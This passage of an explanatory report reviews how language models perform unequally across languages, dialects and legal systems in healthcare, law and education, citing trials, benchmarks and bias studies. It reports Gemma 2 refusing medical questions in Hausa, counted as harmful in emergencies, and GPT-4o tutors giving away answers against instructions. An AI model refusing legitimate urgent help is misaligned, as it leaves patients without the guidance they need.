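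Passing cases to a clinician is safer but needs staff. If a model in Rwanda passed on 30% of those daily questions, nurses would have to answer 18,000 a day. At the study's price of $3.80 per answer, this would cost about $17 million a year, although the researchers think that price was higher than normal.

Deferral can fail completely if no available clinician speaks the patient's language. In the Hausa study, Gemma 2 often refused to answer, and the final rules counted a refusal in an emergency as harmful because it didn't tell the patient to seek urgent care. A clinic could prepare a short message, written and checked by a fluent speaker, that tells patients with danger signs where to go. The system would send it whenever it defers a possible emergency, and an interpreter or bilingual health worker could then take over.

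Machine translation can let a clinician read the patient's message, and in Grimbly's tests, translating questions into English also made models more accurate. But if the model and the clinician both receive the same faulty translation, the clinician may approve a wrong answer. Translations for low-resource languages most need checking and are the hardest to check. Because expert evaluators for these languages are scarce, *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) uses automated scores in eight languages. It also examines whether translations into low-resource languages score well only because they keep English words. It is safer for a health worker to repeat the main facts and the advice back to the patient, with the original message still on screen.

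### A randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the model. During a visit, the model processed the officer's notes and gave advice, including red alerts when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The officers could ignore the advice. The trial did not test a model that answers patients itself and defers hard cases.

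Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the group with the model and 2.0% of 4,654 in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit for patients. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the model, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Officers with the model wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

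Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe in 92% of them and unsafe to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts considered the officers' decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716 cases. They rated the advice neutral or unsafe in only 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice they considered safe. Having a clinician in charge evidently doesn't guarantee that the clinician will use good advice or catch bad advice.

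The model's effect didn't differ detectably by patients' age, sex or time of visit. These analyses didn't divide patients by language, so they can't show whether the advice was as good for patients whose words the officer had to translate for the notes.

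## Law

In law, the distribution of a client's local data depends first on its jurisdiction, the territory or court system whose rules apply. Tenants in Lagos and London have different rights, for example, whereas tuberculosis patients in the two cities take much the same drugs. The distribution also depends on the level of the court, the language of its proceedings, and how witnesses and legal clients speak.

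### The same facts under different laws

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan et al., 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. The prompt therefore has to name the jurisdiction.

Language and jurisdiction don't always coincide. Swiss courts work in several languages within one legal system, and *One Law, Many Languages* (2023) presents tests in five languages based on Swiss legal data. Taiwan and mainland China both write in Chinese but have different laws. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) provides a separate test for Taiwan, which previously lacked large resources of this kind.

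### Errors by court and by city

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts, where most federal cases begin. Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the one that covers California and worst on the one in Washington, D.C., although that court is very influential.

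Those models are long out of date, but a later study also found differences by place. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 posts from a legal advice forum as short problems without place names. They then asked three models from late 2024 for the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers compared the models' summaries with the provisions the models cited.

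| City | Answers citing a law | Accurate | Slightly wrong | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 274 | 138 | 64 | 72 |
| London | 269 | 105 | 52 | 112 |
| Sydney | 271 | 88 | 45 | 138 |

The published error rates are 45%, 55% and 61%, with answers that cited no law treated as free of error. Excluding those answers, the rates are 50%, 61% and 68%. Answers rated "slightly wrong" include some that cited a neighbouring subsection.

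All three cities use English, so language can't explain the gap. Curran and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained more text about the laws of larger places. In Sydney, 39% of the answers citing Australia's federal employment law were wrong, compared with all 32 answers citing the state's tenancy law. But housing questions had the highest error rate in all three cities, so the subject may account for part of that difference.

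### Newer models on three legal systems

Yang and colleagues tested more recent models on about a fifth of the 385 sets of facts in *CrossLex*, under Chinese, Californian and German law. The table gives accuracy in percent for questions that named one jurisdiction. The citation score, out of 100, combines precision and recall, so it also falls when a model cites only one of two expected provisions.

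| Model | China | California | Germany | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.8 | 90.9 | 61.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 50.3 |

The near-perfect scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions on which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer, which removed many that strong models find hard. The Qwen models' German results are more informative. With about 77 test questions per jurisdiction, a gap of more than 30 points is far too large to be chance. Llama did about equally well on all three legal systems, so the German questions can't be much harder for every model.

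In a harder task, models had to match three legal conclusions to their jurisdictions. Claude matched all three correctly in 86.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 in 43.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models confuse legal systems. But the published figures imply that GPT-5.6 got all three matches wrong in most of its failures, whereas swapping two jurisdictions would leave the third match correct. Trouble with the answer format may therefore explain some of the failures.

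Exam scores are a poor way to compare jurisdictions. In *LegalScope* (2026), models averaged 82.5 on British questions, 74.0 on American ones, 65.7 on Australian ones and 60.2 on Chinese ones. In Curran and colleagues' study, by contrast, performance was worse for London than for Los Angeles. *LegalScope* attributes the differences in its scores to the sources and formats of the questions. Exam gains also don't carry over fully to real cases. GPT-5.5 scored 8.3 points higher on the exam at its high setting than at its medium one, but only 1.8 points higher on real cases.

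Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, found that Llama and Gemini models did better in languages whose syntax resembles English. Such languages often have more training text, so the correlation doesn't show that syntax is the cause. The study also used a language model as a grader. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found 650 papers that mentioned such graders, but only 33 focused on multilingual or low-resource settings, and in these, researchers tended to trust the graders too much.

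### When a model guesses the country from the language

Users often forget to say where they live. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short legal and administrative topics, such as "legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese without naming a country.

When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed US law and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. Without that instruction, the models often compared several countries or kept to general principles. Even then, 43% of the American models' answers to Chinese prompts were about China, as were 62% of the Chinese models' answers.

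A tenant in California who writes in Chinese, or one in Sydney who writes in English, could therefore get fluent advice about the wrong country's law. Real users' messages may include more clues than these short topics contained, and the study didn't measure whether anyone acted on wrong advice. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers.

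### Training on local law

Local training can help. A review in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning in a single language consistently beats multilingual pretraining on tasks specific to one jurisdiction. Yang and colleagues found that LoRA adapters trained on *CrossLex* data substantially improved small models' citations. However, they split the data into training and test questions by set of facts, and each of the 55 legal issues had seven sets, so most issues probably appeared in both. The adapters may have memorised which provisions go with which issue. Testing them on new issues would show whether they learned more than those pairings.

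Earlier benchmarks made some of these comparisons possible. *FairLex* (2022) covers cases from the Council of Europe, the US, Switzerland and China in five languages, with attributes such as gender, age and region. FedLegal (2023) applied federated learning to data from Chinese courts. In *FedJudge* (2023), three clients with different tasks trained a legal model together. One had court opinions, one had lay people's questions and one had reasoning problems, so the setup doesn't test what happens when clients need different answers to the same question. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests testing federated legal models on LEXTREME, a set of 18 tasks in 24 languages.

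### How court reporters transcribe AAE

A witness's speech usually reaches a legal model as a transcript, which may already contain mistakes. In *Testifying While Black*, a study that first made news in 2019, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately Philadelphia court reporters transcribe African American English (AAE). The reporters' certification requires at least 95% accuracy but doesn't test them on nonstandard dialects.

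Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, the lead author's summary of the study, gives results for 27 court reporters, a third of the city's official pool. They got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of cases, the transcript changed who did something, what happened, or when or where. The reporters' paraphrases of the speech were wrong 77% of the time.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) describes a court reporter who transcribed "That cop partner been got transferred" as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". The stressed "been" means that the transfer happened long ago, but the transcript omits this and gives the partner a name. Black court reporters were better at paraphrasing but did not transcribe more accurately.

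A court considering automatic transcription should compare it with this human record, not with a perfect one. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (2026) found that both human and AI transcription services made more mistakes with Black English than with Standard American English (SAE), so automation doesn't remove the gap.

Listeners may also distrust a witness they find hard to follow. Rachel Jeantel, a prosecution witness in the 2013 murder trial of George Zimmerman, testified in AAE. According to Criminal Legal News, a juror called her "hard to understand" and "not credible".

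### Verdicts based on a tweet

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models judge defendants by their dialect. They gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant, taken from tweets in African American English or Standardized American English. They then compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the possible outcomes.

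When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models selected conviction in 68.7% of cases with tweets in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% with tweets in Standardized American English (SAE). When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they selected a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, while others differed in content as well as dialect. The published rates combine both kinds, so differences in topic may have contributed to the gaps, although Hofmann and colleagues report that the results were consistent overall.

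The experiment measures prejudice by testing whether a model treats both versions alike, as a fair model would. A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime, so there is no correct verdict against which to measure accuracy. The rates also don't predict how often a model would recommend conviction given a full case file.

Larger models were better at processing African American English but associated it with stronger negative stereotypes. Training with human feedback made models' explicit statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on the stereotypes they associated with the dialect.

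Newer models still show the prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same pairs of tweets. When rating tweets one at a time, all three models scored the SAE versions as more articulate, with effect sizes of about 0.59 to 0.69, but the effect size for determination was below 0.2. These are trait ratings, so they don't show how much dialect would change a newer model's verdicts.

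### What counts as the right answer

A legal answer depends on the place and date, and a higher court may overturn it. Two competent judges can disagree without either having made a clear mistake, and there may be no outcome that settles who was right. Medical raters disagree too, as they did about harmful answers in Hausa, but later tests or the course of an illness can often confirm a diagnosis.

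*TW-LegalBench* has models predict the outcomes of 14,325 criminal judgments in 107 categories of crime. Each case has a definite answer, but that answer is the court's decision, whether or not it was just. If courts had punished speakers of one dialect more harshly, a model that copied the pattern could score higher than a fair one.

Written answers are harder to grade. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) warns that measures of surface similarity may not show whether an argument is legally sound. It also notes that a common template for legal analysis (issue, rule, application, conclusion) suits common-law systems better than civil-law ones. A grader who expects that template might mark down a good German answer for its form.

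Curran and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a summary matched the provision it cited. Even so, the two lawyers agreed substantially but not completely (kappa = 0.66). The lawyers didn't grade the legal advice itself, and an accurate summary of one provision can still leave out an exception in another.

### Checking citations and declining to answer

Checking that a cited law exists would catch very few errors. In Curran and colleagues' study, only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that didn't exist, and these accounted for about 1% of the errors. The other errors were invented sections of real laws or wrong summaries. A useful check therefore involves opening the cited section, comparing it with the answer, and confirming that it applies in the relevant jurisdiction and was in force on the relevant date. Software can do much of this, but a lawyer still has to decide whether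 the provision fits the facts.

When Yang and colleagues added retrieved legal texts to the prompts, the combined score for correct answers and citations improved only a little, so supplying the law to the model isn't enough either.

A legal service should test each jurisdiction and subject separately. *Place Matters* includes 25 problems on each of four subjects. At 60% accuracy, 25 problems give a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a local test needs many more.

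Asking a model the same question several times can help determine when it should decline to answer. When Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times, error rates were lower when the answers agreed more, with a rank correlation of −0.89. However, a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times. The correlation also compares average error rates at different levels of agreement, so it doesn't show how well agreement separates right from wrong answers to individual questions.

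A confidence threshold set for one court may not work for another. Dahl and colleagues found that the models they tested were overconfident and that calibration was worse for lower courts. A threshold set on Supreme Court questions could therefore let through too many wrong answers about district courts.

The service could also have the model decline all questions about a law it handles badly. In Sydney, declining every question answered with the state's tenancy law would have removed 32 wrong answers but lowered the error rate only from 68% to 63%, so the model would have had to decline far more questions.

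### Legal aid and asylum claims

Legal aid offices deal with many problems like those in *Place Matters*, such as unpaid deposits and custody disputes. Dahl and colleagues argue that models pose the greatest risk to people without a lawyer, who may not notice a false answer and whose cases often start in the lower courts, about which models are least accurate.

None of the error rates above come from asylum cases or legal aid in languages such as Tigrinya or Pashto, so they don't measure how often a model would mislead these clients. They do suggest what to test. Asylum seekers often speak a language from a country whose law doesn't govern their claim, so a model that infers the jurisdiction from the language could choose the wrong one. A translation error like the one that turned "been" into "Ben" could also make a truthful account seem inconsistent.

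An adviser can reduce these risks by naming the country and date in every prompt and keeping the original recording. An interpreter can also read the statement back to the client, who can correct names, dates and the order of events before anyone files it.

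## Education

Schools use language models to score essays, comment on drafts and tutor pupils. Related software assesses children's reading aloud and tries to detect AI-written text. Many school tests measure command of standard English, whereas a patient's or witness's dialect should not affect a diagnosis or a verdict. A low score for non-standard writing can therefore be either a mistake by the model or a correct application of the scoring guide.

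### Essay scores by first language

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with a LoRA adapter trained for scoring on 480 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The model scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays on new topics, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. It put 78% of them in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters, whose scores are public only as these bands.

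Among essays that humans placed in the same band (low, medium or high), the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was about 0.3 points in the medium and high bands and 0.2 in the low band, on a scale that ends at 5. In the high band, the model's rating matched the human rating for 86% of essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Uneven training data don't seem to be the cause. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of the training essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

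Gayed gives two possible explanations. The model may penalise features of East Asian writers' English that the rubric doesn't count. Or the essays may differ in quality within a band, for example if German speakers' high-rated essays mostly deserve a 5 and Japanese speakers' mostly a 4. Gayed's figures fit the second explanation well. Humans rated 61% of German speakers' essays high, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'. Ranking all 11 languages by this share gives almost the same order as ranking them by the model's scores within bands (rank correlation 0.96). A group with many high-rated essays probably also has essays nearer the top of each band. But a bias against the lower-ranked groups would produce the same order, and only the unpublished exact scores could help distinguish the explanations.

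### The check at equal human scores

The usual check compares essays from two groups that received the same human score. Suppose a model scores essays by 100 English learners, pupils whom the school classifies as still learning English, and by 400 other pupils:

| Human score | Other pupils | Their average model score | English learners | Their average model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2.5 | 50 | 2.3 |
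| 3 | 200 | 3.0 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| All | 400 | 3.0 | 100 | 2.6 |

The average human scores are also 3.0 and 2.6, so comparing averages shows no problem. But at every human score, the model gives the learners 0.2 points less than the other group. This gap doesn't appear in the averages because the model bunches its scores around 3, which raises low scores, and half of the learners have low scores.

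To get a single figure, the school averages the differences at each human score $s$, weighted by the number of learners $n_s$ there. With $\bar m_s$ for the average model score and $n$ for the total number of learners,

$$D = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\left(\bar m_s^{\,\text{learners}} - \bar m_s^{\,\text{others}}\right) = -0.2$$

If model scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 among essays with the same human score, the standard error of $D$ is about 0.07. The 95% interval for the penalty runs from about 0.06 to 0.34 points, so 100 learners are enough to detect the penalty but not to estimate its size precisely.

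Even an unbiased model can show a small gap, because human scores are noisy. If two raters' scores correlate at $r$, an essay with score $x$ from a group with average $\mu$ has an expected true score of

$$r x + (1-r)\mu$$

*Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.75 for PERSUADE, a public collection of American pupils' essays. At that correlation, with group averages of 3.0 and 2.6, a model that measured true quality perfectly would score learners $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ points lower than others with the same human scores. Noise could therefore explain up to half of the 0.2-point gap in the example. Averaging two raters' scores would reduce the effect of noise to about 0.06 points. Zhang and colleagues could not correct for this in their tests because the public data have only one score per essay.

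### Do human raters show the same gaps?

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays by American pupils on a scale of 1 to 6. English learners scored slightly lower than others (an effect size of 0.34), in line with the human scores. The largest gap they highlight, between Black and Asian or Pacific Islander pupils, was 0.71, and human raters had also scored Black pupils lower. They conclude that GPT-4o added little bias. But they compared averages, and GPT-4o gave mostly 3s and 4s and never a 6, which can hide a penalty, as in the worked example. They suggest comparing essays of equal quality next.

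In an earlier study by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the TOEFL, GPT-4o graded essays much more strictly than humans did. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reports that the model gave 13,000 essays an average score of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from humans. For Asian American pupils the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of 1.1 points compared with 0.9 for pupils overall. The Hechinger Report suggests that this may be because GPT-4o almost never gives the top score of 6, which would affect Asian American pupils most because they wrote the best essays on average. GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three essays, while humans gave it to 732.

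Training scoring models on more examples of rare kinds of essay might help. In the data used by Zhang and colleagues, Asian and Pacific Islander pupils had written only 2.9–6.0% of the real essays on each topic. The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write essays at each score level, then used these essays to train smaller scoring models. They report that adding such essays can reduce large differences between human and AI scores for subgroups, although the models' performance varied by topic.

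Signs of a writer's first language may also affect how a model scores an essay. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether pupils were native speakers and, in separate sessions, to score their essays. It guessed correctly for about 82% of the essays, although always answering "native" would have been correct for about 90%. When it guessed correctly, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, but when it guessed wrongly or was unsure, the error was almost the same for both groups.

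That doesn't prove that GPT-4o marks pupils differently because it recognises their background. The essays it identified as non-native probably contained the most unusual English, which could make them harder to score whether or not it recognised the writer's background. Also, two thirds of the 561 non-native essays answered the same question, about distance learning.

### When the rubric excludes language

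Penalising style is clearly an error if the rubric forbids it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 essays in standard academic English and rewrote each one with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native writers. They told two models with about 70 billion parameters to score the content from 1 to 10 and not to penalise style or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the rewritten essays lost.

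| Rewriting | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Similar changes to answers in mathematics and programming made little difference. The largest reliable loss was 0.4 points, when Qwen marked mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Essays leave the model more room for judgement, but rewriting can also damage them more easily, since a casual version can lose a qualification or a link between two ideas. No human scored the rewritten essays to check that they still deserved the same marks.

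The informal versions used slang such as "u gotta", which is not African American English (AAE). The studies of real essays grouped pupils by race, first language or English-learner status, none of which identifies a pupil's dialect. The best evidence on AAE is still indirect and comes from the experiments in which models rated tweets in AAE as less articulate than the same messages in Standard American English.

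Language should also count for little in scoring science answers. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model, on answers to 21 questions from California's science test, each worth up to two points. They compared the gap between English learners' and other pupils' scores when humans scored the answers and when the models did. The table gives the median gap for models trained on the same number of answers but different mixes of pupils.

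| Learners' answers per question | Human scores | Natural mix | Half learners | Learners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.521 |
| About 1,000 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.311 | 0.283 |
| About 200 | 0.490 | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.143 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models distort the gap only when there are few answers. The gaps are indeed nearly equal with 30,000 answers. The conclusion for 1,000 is weaker, because that group had only five questions, too few for their statistical test to give a p-value below 0.06 however large the distortion is. The model in the bottom right corner has a small gap, but it was right on only 54% of answers, compared with 76% for the natural mix, so the small gap isn't a sign of fairness.

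### What counts as a fair score

All these checks treat the human score as correct, and one side of the dispute accepts this. A university that teaches in English needs to know whether applicants can write it, and applicants can read in the rubric beforehand what counts. If schools have taught some groups worse than others, an accurate test will show a gap, and hiding it would not help those pupils. On this view, a scoring model is fair if it gives the same score as trained raters would.

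Others object that raters and rubrics favour one variety of English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) describes African American English (AAE) as a variety with its own consistent rules, whose speakers face discrimination in education. If two essays argue equally well, a lower score for the one in AAE reflects the writer's dialect more than a lack of skill. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which an automated system reproduced human raters' biases against English learners. Such a system could pass the check that compares groups of students at equal human scores.

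Scoring argument and standard English separately would settle part of this dispute, because a rater could then mark down the grammar without marking down the reasoning. Test makers would still have to decide how much each score should count. They could test whether raters keep the two separate by giving raters the same essay in both varieties, as Jadhav and colleagues did with models.

### Which essays a teacher should see

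At least two people scored each TOEFL essay in Gayed's study. ETS averaged their scores if they differed by no more than one point, and otherwise called in a third rater. A school can use a model as the second rater in the same way. This catches isolated mistakes, but if the teacher and the model both take off a point for dialect, their scores agree and no third rater checks the essay.

Another option is to send essays to a teacher when the scoring model has low confidence. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found scoring models for French language exams well calibrated, and suggests that combining human and machine scores would help with essays on which human raters disagree. A single confidence threshold can work worse for some groups, so schools should compare error rates by group. Confidence scores also won't reveal consistent errors, such as giving a 4 to essays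 that deserve a 6. To find those, teachers need to score a random sample of essays without seeing the model's scores.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) proposes using a small sample of human-scored essays to correct a model's systematic errors. Applying the same correction to every score would not change the 0.2-point penalty for English learners in the worked example. Adding 0.2 points only to English learners' scores would remove the penalty on average, but two identical essays would then get different scores if the school's records listed only one of the writers as an English learner.

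### Schools that train a scoring model together

In *Privacy-Preserved Automated Scoring using Federated Learning for Educational Research*, Latif and Zhai (2025) trained LoRA adapters on science answers from about 1,200 pupils at nine middle schools. The shared model reached 94% accuracy, compared with 93% for a model trained on pooled data. They published no results for individual schools, so the average could include a school where the model works badly.

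The way they combine updates makes this a real concern. The server weights each school in proportion to

$$n_i\, e^{-F_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples and $F_i$ the school's loss. Two equally large schools with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 would get 69% and 31% of the weight. q-FFL does the opposite and favours schools with higher losses. Latif and Zhai want to limit the influence of noisy updates, and accuracy fell by 2.8% when they used simple averaging instead. But a high loss can also mean that a school's pupils write differently, and the nine schools did differ in their pupils' language proficiency.

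Most other federated work in education has different aims. The studies reviewed in *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (2025) predict pupils' performance or analyse learning data, so they don't show how well an adapted language model would serve each school.

### Feedback that changes with a label

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested whether personalised feedback lowers the level of instruction for some pupils. Four models commented on the same 600 essays by American eighth-graders, with and without a sentence in the prompt stating that the pupil was an English language learner. When the prompt included that sentence, the feedback used words such as "spelling", "verb" and "correct" more often, and "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often.

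The 20 words most typical of the labelled feedback rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. Tan and colleagues picked those words from the same feedback, which exaggerates the increase somewhat. The label "Hispanic" also led to more corrections of English, and a learning disability label prompted advice to write shorter, simpler sentences. Names that suggest a pupil's race or sex had smaller and less consistent effects. Human teachers can show similar habits, such as praising minority pupils more and criticising their work less. The study measured only the wording of the feedback, so it doesn't show whether pupils learned less.

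According to the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 tended to score identical writing lower when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school. A tool that comments only on what the essay needs can omit these details.

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared how a teacher and Gemini adapted their feedback to the strength of students' writing. Praise made up 42% of the teacher's comments to stronger writers and 27% of those to weaker writers, who got more comments on the requirements of the task. Gemini praised neither group and asked for elaboration in 57% of its comments to stronger writers and 54% of those to weaker ones. It adapted less than the teacher but held weaker writers to a similar standard.

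Feedback that rewrites sentences poses a further risk for pupils who write in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found a preference for SAE, so when a pupil asks for help with an argument, the feedback may change the dialect as well.

### Tutors that give the answer away

Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, had six models tutor a simulated pupil who had made a mistake in a mathematics problem. A weaker language model played the pupil. The tutor had to lead it to the answer without giving the answer away. If $s$ is the share of conversations in which the pupil reached the answer and $t$ the share in which the tutor revealed it first, the tutoring score is the harmonic mean of $s$ and $s-t$:

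$$\frac{2s(s-t)}{2s-t}$$

The table shows GPT-4o's results in 200 conversations per language.

| Language | Pupil reached the answer | Tutor revealed it first | Tutoring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0% | 2.5% | 94.7% |
| Hindi | 95.0% | 8.5% | 90.5% |
| Farsi | 89.0% | 6.5% | 85.6% |
| Telugu | 77.5% | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Czech | 65.5% | 32.5% | 43.8% |

In Telugu, most simulated pupils still reached the answer, but GPT-4o had often given it to them rather than explaining how to reach it. A school that counted only correct final answers would miss much of this decline in explanation.

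Scarce data can't be the whole cause, since Czech did worst despite having five times Telugu's share of a large collection of web text. The researchers noticed that the Czech conversations kept switching between formal and informal styles. The weaker model's Czech and Telugu may also have been poor, so real pupils might have done better. GPT-4o scored 95% in Telugu, 97% in Czech and 98% in English on a multiple-choice test of identifying pupils' misconceptions, so that test would not have predicted the trouble with tutoring.

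Scores varied widely between models. In Czech, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 70.2% and Mistral Large scored 2.9%. All six models are now old, so a school should repeat such a test with its current model and, if possible, with real pupils.

Even in English, tutoring models have weaknesses that could affect some pupils more than others. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that the models' replies were harder to read than those of expert tutors and less likely to press pupils to explain their reasoning. The paper doesn't report results by group, but harder text is likely to be a bigger problem for English learners.

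Some developers adapt AI tutors to local languages. *SingaKids* (2025) describes a tutor for English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Its developers continued pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 14 billion tokens in these languages. They also trained it on a mix of translation and problem-solving across languages, which they report improved its translation and instruction following. They used another language model to evaluate its teaching, and such an evaluation is weak evidence that children learn more. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) covers ten low-resource African languages and uses dictionaries to generate practice conversations. Its developers have not yet created material directly in those languages, but plan to.

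### Reading aloud to a computer

In an automated reading test, a child reads a passage aloud and speech recognition software counts the words read correctly. If the software fails to recognize a word because of the child's accent or dialect, it records a reading mistake. Suppose a child reads 95 of 100 words correctly and the software marks 8% of those wrong. The child's score drops to about 87, and the school may assign extra reading lessons to a child who doesn't need them.

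Guo and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' speech recognition worked mainly for native pronunciation. That research doesn't measure errors in reading tests, but a school can do so by comparing teachers' scores with the software's on recordings from each group, as with essays.

### False accusations of using AI

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes that study, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays by non-native writers but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The essays that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording, which detectors often treat as a sign of AI.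 When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer essays. But the TOEFL writers and the eighth-graders had written different kinds of essay, so language may not explain the whole difference.

Turnitin, which sells an AI-writing detector, replied that the tool's false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below the recommended minimum of 300 words. This is the company's own account, as reported in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

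Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a human editor revised them. The table gives the share of manuscripts from 2018–2022 that five of the detectors wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
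| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These results neither confirm nor refute the 2023 comparison, because the study included no manuscripts by native writers. They show that the detectors gave very different results for the same human writing, and that polishing the English doesn't reliably prevent false alarms. A low rate of false alarms isn't enough to recommend a detector, because one that never flags anything has a rate of zero, and these older manuscripts contained no AI writing to test whether the detectors would catch it. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the data.

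A detector with MAGE's 16.7% error rate would wrongly flag about five of 30 essays that pupils had written themselves. Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector cannot show the teacher a copied source. Earlier drafts or a conversation with the pupil about the essay would be better evidence.
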